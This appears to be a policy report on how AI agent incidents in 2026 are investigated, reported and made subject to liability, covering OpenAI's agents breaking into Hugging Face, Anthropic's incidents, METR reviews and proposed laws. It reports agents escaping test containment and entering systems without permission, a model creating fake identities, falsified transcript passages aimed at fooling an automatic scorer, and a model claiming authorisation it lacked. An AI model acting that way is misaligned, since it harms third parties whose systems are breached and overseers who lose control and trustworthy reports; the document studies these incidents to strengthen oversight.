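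Asking the model doesn't resolve the matter. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when researchers described the question as a private note, and 13 per cent of the time otherwise. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it was authorised to enter the company's system, but when researchers then asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

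METR (2026) grades incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Deceptiveness is easier to establish because it leaves traces. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the OpenAI transcripts they examined, and the reasoning they saw was aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, not people. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Mythos 5 created fake identities in the British test and that Anthropic itself judged the behaviour severe. Overreach is harder to grade because METR defines it by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its limits, which a forensic investigation has to establish.

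An investigator also needs evidence from outside the transcript. Causes can lie in the system itself (such as training that rewarded probing), in its setting (such as an impossible task, an open connection or a message from another agent), or in the steps of one run (such as misreading a certificate). A transcript shows the steps well, the setting partly and the training hardly at all. An investigator who has only transcripts will therefore tend to explain an incident by what the agent did, and may miss what its developer did months earlier.

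### Who investigates

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, whether they would have gone further, which training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would work. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Answering some questions might require retraining a model with part of its data removed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

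The investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. Wijk and colleagues spent six days there and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They called the exercise an excellent precedent. With more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, they could establish in detail what the agents did and wrote, but not which training had made them behave that way.

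Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four incidents. The terms give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension. They also let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk with employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

METR did publish two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic had a right of veto but did not use it to remove anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, but it also shows the limits of wide access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence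 that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot check its conclusions against that evidence. Investigators who work by agreement with a company are in a weaker position than the NTSB, which published its own findings about Uber.

### What companies must report, and who is liable

In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised, and to say whether it had restricted what the outside investigators could see. Three weeks later, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. The hearing's title, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks",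 framed the break-ins as a security problem, although by cause they were an accident.

One dispute is about which models should be subject to reporting rules. The Next Web notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had built that model for internal research and never meant to release it. A rule that applies only to released products would miss accidents in testing, when developers often switch safeguards off.

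Another question is what should trigger a report. METR's survey of several developers in May counted 44 incidents in which agents *deliberately* acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic's three incidents would hardly have met that description under its July diagnosis, but the Mythos 5 case might under the September one. If the duty to report depends on the cause, a company can reasonably stay silent until it has settled the cause, which may take months. Basing the duty on an observable fact, such as an agent entering a system without the owner's permission, avoids this delay, but the company still has to notice the incident. Anthropic found its January incident seven months late, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected anything themselves.

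Aviation and health care also collect reports of near misses, because near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. For AI agents, a near miss might be a blocked attempt to leave a test environment. OpenAI's observations in May could have served as a similar warning if the people handling the July outage had known about them and understood their importance.

Intention also matters for liability. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, points out that a human who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and no person at OpenAI intended the break-in. A victim might instead sue the company for negligence, but would have to prove that it had been careless. Lawmakers' first proposals after the incident dealt with prevention. According to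 Lieu's office, one bill would let federal authorities halt AI models, and another would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would give the definition of an accident legal force. If the clause applies no matter how careful the developer was, Hugging Face would not have to prove what OpenAI's managers knew in May, and no court would have to decide whether the agents were mistaken or misaligned.

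Courts would still have to decide what counts as an unintended action. Anthropic intended Claude to attack a fictional company. A developer could argue that the attack was intended and only the target was wrong, so a workable law would have to consider the action together with its target. It would also have to divide responsibility between a developer and a testing partner such as Irregular, since a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left internet access open.
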